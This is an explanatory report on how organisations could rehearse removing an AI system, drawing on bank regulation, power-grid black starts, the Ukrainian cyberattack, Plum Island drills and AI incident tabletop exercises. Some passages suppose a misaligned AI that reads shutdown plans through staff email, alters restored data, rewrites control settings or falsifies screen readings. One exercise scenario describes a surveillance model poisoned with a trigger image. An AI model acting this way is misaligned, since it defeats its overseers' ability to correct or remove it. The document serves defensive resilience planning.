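DORA gives supervisors direct oversight of suppliers that they designate as critical. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designated the first group in November 2025. They collected the registers of contracts that banks and other firms keep, then assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

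EU regulators have designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under DORA. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, a summary by the law firm TLT. Google develops its own AI models, but no specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI is on the list.

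Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, but he gave no timetable. Article 31 already lets a supplier apply for designation and requires a decision within six months.

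Designation would let supervisors inspect an AI developer and make recommendations to it. This could give banks better information about a model's faults than they could get alone. But Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators could have only limited control over the designated cloud providers. Like the British regime for critical third parties, designation would also do little to help a bank manage without the supplier.

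Another gap would remain even with designation, because banks often reach a model through another company's software and write a separate exit plan for each contract. A bank might have four products from four suppliers, all built on the same model, with each plan listing one of the other three as the alternative. Each plan would look reasonable on its own, but all four would fail if the bank had to stop using that model. To detect this, the bank would have to compare the plans and ask every supplier which model it uses.

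### Would an orderly exit plan work in an emergency?

A plan for an orderly exit would help with permanent replacement, because the bank would already know which suppliers could take over and what data they would need. It would be of little use in the first few days of an emergency, because it relies on the old supplier to keep the service going, answer questions and return the data in good condition. DORA requires contracts to cover the return of data and assistance during incidents, but a bank can't safely use a compromised supplier's data without checking it. A supplier may also be unable to honour a transition period at all, a risk illustrated by the sudden loss of a Claude model in June 2026.

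Under the EU rules, banks' exit plans must allow for unexpected termination, and banks must check before signing whether sanctions or embargoes could interrupt a foreign supplier's service. Article 28(8) also requires contingency measures to keep the business running if a supplier fails. A bank that carefully followed all of these provisions would have most of an emergency removal plan.

A bank's continuity plan and exit plan may both fail to cover an emergency removal, in which the model stops at once and never returns. The continuity plan would provide a fallback only for the hours or days until the model was expected back, and the exit plan would provide none because it relies on the old model working until the new one is ready. The bank in the example would need its fallback for 210 days, and staff who can process loan applications by hand for a weekend may not be able to do so for seven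 months.

### The EU tests against the five questions

None of the required tests necessarily stops the live AI system. A switchover test may stop the main system while the same model runs elsewhere, penetration testers have to limit disruption to live services, and a bank can test an exit plan on paper. The companion regulation addresses real load better, because it requires continuity tests to show that critical functions can run for a sufficient time, but like the UK rules it sets no minimum volume.

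Banks choose the dates of their own yearly tests. Threat-led tests follow the European framework TIBER-EU and, like CBEST tests, are normally run without warning the defenders.

The rules are fairly demanding about the loss of people and tools, at least in planning. Regulation 2024/1774 requires recovery plans to consider the failure of a supplier, the absence of key staff and attacks by insiders. The insider scenario is probably the closest to a misaligned AI, since an insider also has legitimate access and knows how the bank works. A bank could adapt it by treating the AI as the insider and ruling out the use of any account or log that the AI could have altered.

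The same regulation requires recovery plans to state the conditions for declaring success, but exit plans need only a timetable, with no such conditions. The bank in the example could test part of its exit plan by sending a small share of real loan applications to the second supplier and timing how long staff take to become willing to rely on its answers.

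## Restarting a power grid from a total blackout

After a total blackout, a grid operator has almost nothing running, and most of its power stations can't start without electricity from the grid they normally feed. Engineers call a restart without outside power a black start. A bank that halts an AI model, by contrast, still has its other computers, its staff and its electricity.

Grid operators have planned for black starts for decades. They cannot switch off a whole country to test a plan, so they test it in parts. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gives a rare chance to compare such partial tests with a real restart, which is useful for anyone who can only partially rehearse removing an AI system.

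### How a black start works

The operator first splits the dead network into sections. If everything stayed connected, the first small generator to start would have to meet the demand of whole cities. *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, by the Spanish power company Endesa, explains that the national operator divides the transmission grid into small islands while it asks certain hydroelectric plants to start.

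Hydro plants are well suited to restarting a grid because they need little power to start. A large coal, gas or nuclear station has to run pumps, fans and lubrication systems before it can generate anything. A hydro plant can open its water gates and magnetise its generator with a battery or a small diesel engine.

The plant then energises a route, known in North America as a cranking path, to a larger power station. A long high-voltage line with no load at the far end pushes the voltage up, so the generator has to hold it down by absorbing reactive power. Transformers can also draw a heavy surge of current when they are switched on.

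Once the larger station has power for its pumps, it needs demand to supply, because big thermal units run badly at very low output. The operator therefore reconnects customers in blocks, a district or a large factory at a time, and brings on more generation to match. One plant usually sets the frequency for the island and the others follow it.

Joining the islands is the last stage. Before closing the switch between two of them, operators match their frequency, their voltage and the timing of their alternating current, because a mismatch can cause a surge that knocks out both. The combined island is more stable than either part and can take on larger blocks of load.

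Claims about how long restoration takes are easy to misread, because an operator can truthfully announce that the grid is back while many homes still have no power. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, the public version of the official inquiry into the 2025 blackout, separates restoration into three stages. First, a point on the transmission grid regains voltage. Then enough generation becomes available there to supply a block of demand, and finally the local distributor connects the customers.

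### Why a block that is too large brings down an island

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and the frequency falls whenever demand exceeds supply. Hundreds of heavy spinning generators normally slow any change in frequency, but a newly restarted island of the grid may have only one.

Suppose a single 100 MW hydro plant is supplying 20 MW to an island. Its spinning machinery stores 250 megajoules of energy, and its turbine can raise output by 2.5 MW every second. When the control room connects a new block of demand, the extra power comes at first out of the machine's rotation, so the machine slows down until the turbine catches up. Ignoring the small relief from motors that draw less power as they slow, the frequency falls by:

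fall in Hz = 50 × block² ÷ (4 × stored energy × rate of increase) = 0.02 × block²

A 5 MW block lowers the frequency by 0.5 Hz, which is harmless. A 10 MW block lowers it by 2 Hz, to 48 Hz, before the turbine meets the added demand after four seconds. A 15 MW block would lower it by 4.5 Hz if the plant stayed connected. Generators in Spain have to tolerate frequencies down to 47.5 Hz, according to the Spanish government, and may disconnect below that to protect themselves. The island reaches 47.5 Hz in two seconds, when the turbine has added only 5 of the 15 MW. The plant disconnects and everyone on the island loses power again, although the total demand of 35 MW was barely a third of what the plant could supply.

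The fall in frequency grows with the square of the block of load being reconnected, so the limit here is about 11 MW. A control room can exceed this by accident because fridges, heaters and pumps all start together after several hours without power, and a district that normally takes 10 MW may briefly take 15. Rooftop solar panels are a second source of error. They stay off for a few minutes after power returns, then start generating and remove some of the demand that the plant was balancing.

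Two identical islands joined together have twice the stored energy of one and can raise output twice as fast, so the same 15 MW block lowers their shared frequency by only about 1.1 Hz.

### What North American operators have to test

In the United States and much of Canada, grid operators follow standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved NERC's current restoration standards, EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3.

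EOP-005 requires a test of every black-start unit at least once every three calendar years. The unit must start without support from the grid and energise a busbar, the conductor that links the lines at a substation. If the unit can't be connected to a busbar during the test, the tester may instead confirm that it would be able to energise one, for example by checking that the switch would close. The transmission operator decides how long each test must last.

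NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* also requires operators to verify at least every five years that the whole plan would work, by analysing real events, by simulation or by testing. They must show that the black-start units can meet the power needs of the cranking paths and supply the first loads, and establish where those loads are and how large they need to be.

An operator can therefore comply for decades without energising a cranking path. In a simulation, engineers can try the 15 MW block as often as they like without cutting anyone's power. But a model includes only the faults its builders thought of, and a simulated plant will start even if the real plant has a flat battery.

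The North American reliability standard EOP-005 requires restoration training for control-room staff every year. EOP-006 requires each reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid across a large region, to hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year. The coordinator must invite every grid operator and black-start plant in the restoration plan to at least one of these every two years. Neither standard sets a deadline for restoring power.

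In 2016 FERC and NERC reviewed how nine volunteer utilities applied these rules and found most of their restoration plans thorough and detailed. A follow-up in 2018 found that some utilities had lost black-start units as old plants closed, although all those reviewed still had enough. Some had gone beyond the required tests by also starting the next power station along the path. Those utilities changed their restoration plans because of what they learned, which suggests that the required tests had missed something.

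The February 2021 freeze in Texas exposed a more serious weakness, because the cold that nearly brought down the state's grid also disabled plants needed to restart it. The grid came within minutes of collapse, and the federal inquiry found that more than half of its black-start units had an outage, ran at reduced output or failed to start at some point during the event. A test in mild weather can't reveal this shared cause of failure.

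### Great Britain's deadline and live trials

Great Britain, unlike North America, has set a time limit for restoring power. According to the *Electricity System Restoration Standard* from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), NESO must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. This capability must be in place by 31 December 2026. BEIS, the government department that introduced the standard, wanted faster restoration and a consistent approach across the regions.

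Some of the supporting rules are late, with less than four weeks until the deadline. NESO wanted a related change to the Grid Code, the industry's technical rulebook, to take effect by then, though it did not consider this critical. On the current timetable, the proposal will not reach the energy regulator Ofgem for a decision until late spring 2027.

There are also signs of uncertainty about the first few hours. While consulting on its *Assurance Framework 2026–27*, NESO asked transmission owners whether they were confident that they could put at least two local joint restoration plans into action in each region within 2.5 hours of a national outage being declared. Each plan sets out how to build one island around a black-start plant. NESO also asked the local distribution companies whether the Grid Code would make them reconnect demand quickly enough. These are sensible questions, but a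 company's confidence is much weaker evidence than a timed start.

NESO must be able to restore 60% of demand within a day of a total blackout, and it has to demonstrate this without having one. Its *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024) covers training, buying restoration services and the main risks to the strategy. These could all be in good order on 1 January 2027 without anyone knowing whether NESO would meet the target.

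Britain has tested one part of its approach more realistically. The large power stations that used to provide black starts have been closing, so NESO's predecessor worked with the network company SP Energy Networks and the consultancy TNEI to find out whether smaller generators on local networks could take over. Their project, Distributed ReStart, ran live trials in Scotland with hydropower in Galloway, a biomass plant near Chapelcross and a battery at Redhouse in Fife. At each site, engineers isolated a section of real network, started the local source without outside power and used it to energise lines and transformers.

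The trials showed that local sources could restore power to a dead section of network. Engineers kept customers on their normal supply throughout, so the trials did not test how such a source would cope with thousands of homes. NESO has since used the project in its planning. Its *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2024/2025* sets out the findings and what NESO is doing about them, and NESO (2025) records a revision in March 2024 that took account of the project.

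### Why nobody rehearses the whole thing

A deliberate national blackout would endanger people, including those who rely on medical equipment at home. It could damage machinery, and if the restart failed, the operator would have caused a real emergency. The result would also apply only to that day's weather and the plants working at the time.

Each partial test covers some of the five questions about a drill but not others. A unit test stops and restarts a real power plant, but on a known date and often with little or no outside load. The Scottish trials used real wires but didn't involve ordinary customers. In a simulator, instructors can surprise the operators and take away their telephones, but none of the equipment is real. Only Great Britain has a firm time limit for full restoration, and it can't black out the whole grid to test whether it would meet that limit.

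### The Iberian blackout as a real test

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, rising voltage in Spain set off a chain of generator disconnections that blacked out Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate and summarises the investigation in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel, which published its final report in March 2026, blamed many interacting factors, especially weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage.

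Spain restarted its grid with electricity from France and Morocco and added black-start plants later, while Portugal began with two black-start plants of its own (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). Portugal is therefore the better test of a true black start. The times below come from ENTSO-E (2025) and the Spanish government.

| Milestone | Local time | Time since the blackout |
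|---|---:|---:|
| France energises a first line into Spain | 12:44 | 11 minutes |
| First Spanish customers reconnected (31 MW at Irún) | 13:07 | 34 minutes |
| First Portuguese black-start plant running | 16:11 | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| Second Portuguese black-start plant running | 17:26 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Portugal receives power from Spain | 18:36 | 6 hours 3 minutes |
| Portuguese transmission grid complete | 00:22 | 11 hours 49 minutes |
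| Spanish transmission grid complete | about 04:00 | about 15½ hours |
| 99.95% of Spanish demand supplied | 07:00 | 18 hours 27 minutes |

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, first expected restoration to take six to ten hours. Bloomberg's *Why Restarting a Power Grid After Massive Collapse Is So Hard* (2025) described that estimate as optimistic the same evening. Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that every transmission substation had power by 04:00 the next morning, but that supply to customers took until 07:00. The government inquiry did not count supply as fully restored until 14:36, about 26 hours after the collapse.

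Much of the plan worked. Several Spanish hydro plants had begun black starts by about 13:30, and eight black-start islands were running by 15:30, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. All the nuclear stations had secure outside power for their essential equipment by 14:46. Operators joined the main Spanish islands between 17:49 and 19:53. The number of thermal units connected to the grid rose from one at 15:14 to 31 by 03:09 the next day.

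Attempts to build islands from local plants failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report. Operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring zones. Spain had divided the mainland into seven restoration zones. The failures appear to have affected five, though a zone could lose one island and keep another.

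Portugal's two black-start plants, which Enlit identifies as the gas-fired Tapada do Outeiro and the hydroelectric Castelo de Bode, both succeeded only after earlier attempts had failed. NESO wants two local plans under way in every British region within 2.5 hours, and the faster Portuguese plant took over an hour longer than that. Portugal had not promised to meet the British target, but the target looks demanding by comparison.

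Smaller faults also delayed the restoration. The connection from Morocco dropped out at 14:34, and the southern island had to start again. A faulty circuit breaker at Cartelle, in Galicia, delayed one of the lines to Portugal by five hours. Some distribution companies couldn't operate their substations remotely even after power had returned, so they sent crews to do it by hand. The crews then had trouble communicating with the control centres.

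Power Magazine reports that the transmission operators' own voice systems kept working while those of distributors and power plants failed. A restart depends on all three groups talking to each other, so a transmission operator with a working phone system could still be unable to reach the plant it needed.

### What the tests had promised

The EU's emergency and restoration code requires plants that provide black starts to test that ability at least every three years. The standard test checks whether a plant can start from a complete shutdown, without outside power, within a set time. The Spanish inquiry describes a different kind of failure, in which several plants legally required to provide black starts could not do so stably and joined the system only once power had reached them from another electrical island.

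A plant could pass the standard test and still fail in this way, because starting a generator is easier than holding an island steady as demand and solar output change. Comparing each plant's failure with its last test result would be useful, but the government redacted the plants' names and the details from the public version of its inquiry.

The panel recommended making realistic black-start and island tests mandatory every three years, with the generators in different operating modes and with specific demands such as hydro pumps or batteries. Digital Substation adds that the tests should also follow any significant change to a plant's voltage controls or protection systems. This is a good rule because a pass from three years ago is weak evidence that equipment altered since then will still work.

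ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides from the panel's press briefing, also covers communication and reconnection during restoration. The panel recommends that grid operators and key power plants have at least 24 hours of voice and data links that don't rely on public networks. It also recommends that transmission operators, distributors and important grid users train together at least every three years. All of the recommendations are voluntary.

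heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* concludes that the restoration worked despite all sorts of problems, and Spain's 18½ hours would have comfortably met the British standard. But Spain had live grids on two of its borders. Great Britain's links to its neighbours are undersea direct-current cables, and only some of them can energise a dead network. If Spain had relied entirely on its own black-start plants, the failures in so many regions would probably have delayed restoration much more.

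### Testing an AI removal in parts

An organisation that depends on an AI system around the clock can test in parts in the same way, but it should focus most on how the parts work together. Some American utilities did this by starting the next power station as well as the first. A network operator that has halted an AI load-balancing system could similarly check that the older software starts, then let it control real equipment on one part of the network long enough to see demand rise and fall.

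A newly restarted section of a power grid can collapse if every fridge in a district starts at once. Similarly, a team that can handle 100 cases an hour on an ordinary day may be overwhelmed if six hours of waiting cases arrive together. A team taking over from an AI system should therefore decide in advance how many cases to release at a time, and drills should include a realistic backlog.

The Iberian operators had an important advantage over an organisation removing a misaligned or compromised AI. Investigators found no sign of a cyber attack, so the operators did not need to suspect that an attacker had falsified the readings on their screens.

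## Running and restoring a grid when its control computers cannot be trusted

In December 2015, grid operators in Ukraine could not trust their screens. Engineers faced the same problem in a series of American exercises between 2018 and 2020. Both groups were in a similar position to a utility with a compromised AI, because the equipment they would normally have used to diagnose the problem was part of it.

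### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, opened breakers at more than 50 substations and sabotaged the equipment for closing them remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power. The companies took their control systems offline, which left them with a poor view of their networks, and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand. They restored power in six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

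The substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, E&E News reported in 2016, and the crews knew where to drive and which breakers to look for. Robert Lee of Dragos and Tim Conway of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, both helped to investigate the attack. They explain in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the operators already knew what to do when lightning or a breakdown disabled equipment. The companies could fall back on manual operation during the attack only because they had kept that option for such failures. Lee and Conway warn against treating the six-hour restoration as a defensive success.

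Restoring automation took far longer than restoring power. Crews were still operating the substations manually more than two months later, and Lee and Conway say the companies went without automation for almost a year. A drill that ended when power returned, after six hours, would have covered less than a thousandth of a year-long outage of the control system.

The Ukrainian outage was also too small to show much about a larger emergency. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), rates the effect on the power system as low because the outage was short and most of Ukraine kept its supply.

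An American government team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations and published its advice in ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). The team wanted operators to write and rehearse contingency plans that assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", an assumption that fits a misaligned AI equally well.

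### The exercises on Plum Island

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, tested how utilities would cope with an attacker who stayed in their systems during a black start. It spent $118 million on a five-year programme called Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS). Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* reports five drills on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York.

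For the drill of 1 to 7 November 2018, the organisers built a small grid unconnected to the mainland's. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* describes overhead lines, 40 or 50 breakers and substations housed in trailers. The lines were live, at 13.2 kilovolts. More than 100 people took part. Engineers from real utilities ran two mock power companies, researchers from seven groups supplied experimental tools, and an opposing team attacked throughout.

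In the scenario, the region had been without power for a month and the backup batteries were flat. The crews had to start with a diesel generator, work outwards through the substations and keep one derelict building supplied no matter what. Inflatable dancing figures on the building showed whether it had power. Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*, reports that one of the companies first restored power by the Ukrainian method. Its staff assumed that the computers were showing false information and went out to flip the switches by hand.

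Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) describes a good deal that then went wrong. The researchers spent a whole day investigating a suspected attack that turned out to be a harmless anomaly in the grid. Rain grounded a balloon meant to detect where electricity was flowing. When a tool needed adjusting, its developers waited an hour or two for the next ferry. On the sixth day, the organisers launched a data-wiping attack that forced the crews to rebuild much of their network configuration. One of the two companies lost power, but the crews had restored power to the building by the end of the seventh day.

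In other drills, the attackers made a closed breaker appear open and dimmed a device's screen so that crews wasted time diagnosing equipment that was working. Once, the grid collapsed moments after power returned to the island's key sites. Brian Lynn, a trainer at the grid operator PJM who advised DARPA, compared the work to repairing hurricane damage while the hurricane is "still on top of you".

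The 2018 drill followed an October tabletop exercise on the same scenario, in which officials discussed their policy options. The tabletop exercise ended with the energy secretary issuing emergency orders, including one to supply the critical building. In the drill on the island, carrying out that order took a week.

Walter Weiss, who managed RADICS, said tabletop exercises lack the depth and urgency of a real event and might not reveal problems in response plans, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Federal Researchers Simulate Power Grid Cyberattack, Find Holes in Response Plan* (2018). The dimmed screen supports this, because a tabletop facilitator would have to think of it before including it in a script, and participants would hear it described instead of standing in front of a machine that seemed dead.

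The US Energy Department still runs exercises on the island under the name Liberty Eclipse. More than 250 people took part in 2025, according to the department's *Powering Resilience* (2025). Kaber Esplin, an IT manager at a small Utah utility who took part, said that the security staff saw an alert but the operations staff did not know what it meant for the grid. The account appears in NRECA's *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out-of-the-Box Cybersecurity Training for Co-ops This Fall* (2026), which also advertised places in the exercise. Removing an AI system could easily stall at the same point, with one team certain that the model is misbehaving and another unable to tell which equipment is at risk.

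### What a utility could copy when removing an AI

The Plum Island crews checked the grid's condition without relying on its control system. Weiss gave DARPA (2021) the example of a substation that appears to have power when it doesn't, so nobody goes to restore it and a whole area may stay dark. One of the experimental tools checked for voltage on the far side of a breaker to see whether the breaker was really open. If someone had operated the breaker without permission, a technician could set it to local control, in which most breakers ignore remote commands. The tool's developer reports in *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (T&D World, 2020) that it had given an accurate picture in every exercise up to then.

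A utility that halts a load-balancing AI may find that the AI was also supplying the figures on the control room's screens. Crews would then have to take their own measurements, and a few spot checks would not be enough. Suppose an attacker has falsified the readings for 5 of 50 breakers. A crew that checks 10 breakers at random has a 31% chance of missing all five, and a crew that checks 20 has a 7% chance. The utility should also find out how its checking tools work, since some of the tools used on Plum Island relied on machine learning. A tool built on the same model as the suspect AI would not be an independent check.

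Communications need the same separation. In Ukraine, the attackers cut the backup power to a telephone exchange and flooded a call centre with fake calls. On Plum Island, the researchers' phones ran on local networks with no link to the internet, and the National Guard provided radio equipment. If an AI agent has access to staff email, whoever controls it could also read the plan for shutting it down. Staff would need to plan the removal over a channel that the AI has never been able to reach, and a drill would test whether they can find each other's numbers without the company directory.

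For rebuilding, E-ISAC and SANS recommend keeping a vaulted copy of known-good project files, control logic and firmware (the software built into devices). They also want utilities to be able to rebuild their computers from bare machines, which they call a "cyber blackstart". In Ukraine, those copies would have had to be quite old to predate the break-in. Idaho National Laboratory thinks the attackers probably first got into the Ukrainian companies' networks in May 2014, 19 months before the blackout. A company that kept only its last two yearly copies might have found that both were made after the attackers got in.

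The order of the work also matters. On Plum Island, a clean component could be reinfected almost immediately if crews connected it to a dirty one, so they cleaned each substation before joining it to the rest. Similarly, a utility removing an AI should cancel the AI's accounts before restoring any data, or the AI could alter the restored copy. The utility could then reconnect one system at a time.

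The comparison no longer holds when the utility considers putting the AI back, because engineers can use a voltmeter to check whether a breaker is open but have no instrument for checking whether a model's aims are sound.

### What CI Fortify asks operators to practise

In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative on operating during a successful attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre had published guidance under the same name, *CI Fortify* (2025), the previous October. CISA wants operators to be able to cut their industrial systems off from business networks and outside companies while continuing to provide essential services. If isolation fails, they should be ready to replace the affected systems or run the plant manually, and should practise doing so, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state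 cyberattacks* (2026).

Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* gives the timescale as weeks or months. Operators should identify their critical customers, including military sites and other lifeline services, and set targets for supplying them. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's summary, adds that operators should check whether any recovery procedures depend on a licensing server or a business network. This check is sensible because a backup copy of the control software is useless if it has to contact its manufacturer before it starts.

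In July, CISA and allied agencies followed up with a six-step guide to isolation. It advises organisations to build dedicated isolation points into their industrial systems, according to *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026).

In its earlier guidance on AI, CISA did not ask operators to rehearse removing an AI system. CI Fortify partly fills that gap, though its purpose is defence against hostile states. A plant that disconnects from outside companies loses any AI that runs in a supplier's cloud, so a full isolation drill also rehearses losing that AI. An AI installed on the plant's own equipment would keep running after the isolation, so the operator needs to add a step to the drill to switch it off.

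### Locked Shields and who gets the training

Locked Shields is an annual exercise run from Tallinn by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. In 2026 it involved more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, according to the centre's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the SANS Institute supplied a working power generation system with real industrial controls for 16 teams to protect.

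Conway says the main aim is to learn to operate infrastructure through a successful attack, rather than to stop the attack. Removing an AI requires the same skill, but the power engineers who would have to keep a real plant running are mostly absent. The SANS Institute describes the participants as almost all military, and says most of them don't work with industrial control systems in their day jobs. Liberty Eclipse does train power engineers, but only a small share of American utilities can attend in any year.

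### Fewer switches and fewer people

Ukraine's method needed manual switches and people near enough to reach them. Newer plants often have fewer of both. Marty Edwards, then director of ICS-CERT, told E&E News in 2016 that companies with sites scattered across several states have a harder time maintaining manual control.

If a crew needs half an hour at each substation and an hour to drive there, it can cover four in six hours, so 13 crews can cover 50 substations in that time. If the drive takes three hours, each crew can cover only one, and the company needs 50 crews. Staying in manual operation is harder still. If 10 of the substations need someone present day and night, the company needs 48 people working 35 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness.

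Some equipment has no useful manual mode. Solar farms and batteries feed the grid through electronics that software adjusts many times a second, too fast for a human to take over. Staff can disconnect them or perhaps fix their output, but either step makes the grid less flexible at a time when it needs more flexibility.

Security experts disagreed about the remedy. Michael Assante of SANS and two colleagues wanted to give the most important equipment simple controls that nobody can reprogram, and to put more people back on site. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable called the pursuit of manual operation "a step backward" and preferred better patches and safer code. Thomas's approach would make break-ins rarer, but it would not help once an attacker is inside, or with a misaligned AI, which can go wrong without a break-in.

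The objection is strong against a plan to run a modern grid entirely by hand, but weaker against removing an AI, because a utility can often return to its earlier conventional automation without sending out crews. To do so, it must have kept that automation working and prevented the AI from changing it. If the AI could rewrite the settings of the machines that control the plant, the utility can't trust those machines either and will need the switches and crews to run the grid by hand.

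### The five questions

In Ukraine, the companies lost their control systems without warning and supplied real customers by operating the grid manually. This tested the fallback more severely than any planned exercise safely could. It had no pass mark because it wasn't a drill. The result applies to networks that have manual switches and enough people to work them.

The Plum Island drills used real equipment, but the organisers had installed it for the purpose, and the load was tiny. The island's working laboratory stayed on a separate supply. Participants knew the dates but not what the attackers would do. The drills' main strength was that they took away participants' tools. At the start of one, Weiss cut the power to the experts' conference room, and anyone without spare laptop batteries or a headlamp could do very little.

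The pass mark, which required the crews to supply power to the critical building, was much less reliable. The organisers made the attacks harder whenever the crews were doing well, and Defense One judged that the crews were almost certain to succeed, but only narrowly. This is a reasonable way to find the limits of experimental tools, but it can't show whether a particular utility is ready.

CI Fortify's service targets could provide a better pass mark. To pass, an operator might have to supply a hospital and a waterworks for two weeks with every outside connection cut and its own AI switched off. But CISA accepts tabletop exercises as well as drills, so an operator could follow its advice without disconnecting anything.

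## Exercises that simulate an AI incident

Since 2024, governments and research organisations have held exercises in which an AI system is the source of the problem. The best documented are tabletop exercises for officials, AI companies and security experts, which last a few hours. These discussions cover the start of removing an AI system fairly well, including who calls whom and who decides. Participants have talked about running a service without the AI, but they have not had to do it in any published exercise.

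### CISA's two exercises and the playbook

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA reports that the four-hour exercise involved more than 50 AI experts from AI companies such as OpenAI and Scale AI, large technology suppliers, specialist security firms, and agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency.

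Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose the scenario of its tabletop exercise at the time, but Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) outlines it. Hackers got past an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email system. The organisers split the discussion into three parts and kept some government participants out until the last, so the companies had to work with newcomers after the incident had happened. An operator removing an AI would have the same difficulty if it called in a regulator or supplier several hours late.

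An AI that guards email is one of the easier systems to do without, because an organisation can return to ordinary filters and put up with more junk mail. CISA's second exercise came closer to critical infrastructure. AI companies and infrastructure operators used it to test a draft playbook for AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The operators were already building AI into their operational systems, so they were the right people to rehearse removing it. But in September 2025 CISA's page for the series offered only the first exercise's scenario, so outsiders can't tell whether the operators discussed working without their AI.

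CISA's published aims for the two exercises were to explore information sharing, examine how companies respond to a multi-stage incident, find weaknesses in response plans and resilience, and assess what government and industry need from each other. Removing the AI system could fit under resilience, but CISA does not mention it.

CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025 to help government, industry and foreign partners coordinate their response to AI security incidents. A utility with a compromised load-balancing AI could use such a playbook to work out whom to tell, but it would need its own plan for balancing the load.

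### An airport with a poisoned model

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI ran an exercise with a scenario much closer to the real removal of an AI system, in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that 200 professionals of 20 nationalities attended, plus 50 facilitators and observers. In each room, a crisis manager and an expert in AI security revealed the scenario in stages and asked participants what they would do. The organisers' timeline ran from 2.30pm to 5pm.

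In the scenario, the two fictional victims, a financial company and Northgate airport, used the same AI supplier. Opportunistic attackers exploited a flaw in the supplier's open-source office assistant to steal data from the financial company. Meanwhile, a state-backed attacker had broken into the supplier and poisoned the training data for a video surveillance model. After the airport deployed the model, the attacker used a trigger image to make it behave erratically, and the airport was eventually evacuated because of a false alarm.

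ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* records that many participants wanted to start by isolating the compromised system, cutting its internet connection but leaving the power on to preserve evidence. This probably wouldn't have stopped the model, though it is good advice for most hacked computers. The model was running on the airport's own premises and the trigger reached it as an image, so it could have kept raising false alarms offline. The airport would also have had to disconnect the model from whatever acted on its alarms. Participants in a discussion can agree to cut the internet connection and move on, but in a functional exercise they would see the alarm go off again.

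Participants also proposed a "controlled downgrade" of critical AI systems, or quarantining them while essential operations continued. ANSSI recommends manual procedures for replacing or bypassing AI in critical processes. Because retraining a model is expensive, it also suggests temporarily replacing the model with another. A functional exercise could test each of these fallback and replacement steps.

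| Proposal | What a functional exercise could check |
|---|---|
| Cut the internet connection but leave the power on | Whether the model still reacts to the trigger image |
| Downgrade to a simpler system | Whether the older software still works with the current cameras |
| Use another model temporarily | Whether it misses real threats, and whether the attacker could have poisoned it too |
| Return to manual procedures | Whether the airport has enough guards to watch the screens |

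The manual option could be the hardest. Suppose the airport has 800 cameras and one guard can watch 16 at a time. It would need 50 guards on duty at once, and staffing those posts around the clock would take 240 people working 35 hours a week. The airport could watch only the most important cameras, but it would need to have chosen them beforehand.

The participants seem to have disagreed about how much existing crisis plans need to change. ANSSI's summary at one point calls for a significant overhaul, but concludes that organisations only need to account for AI's particular features in their current plans. The milder conclusion is reasonable for communications and legal duties but less convincing for recovery, because ordinary plans usually assume that staff can trust the system again once they have repaired it.

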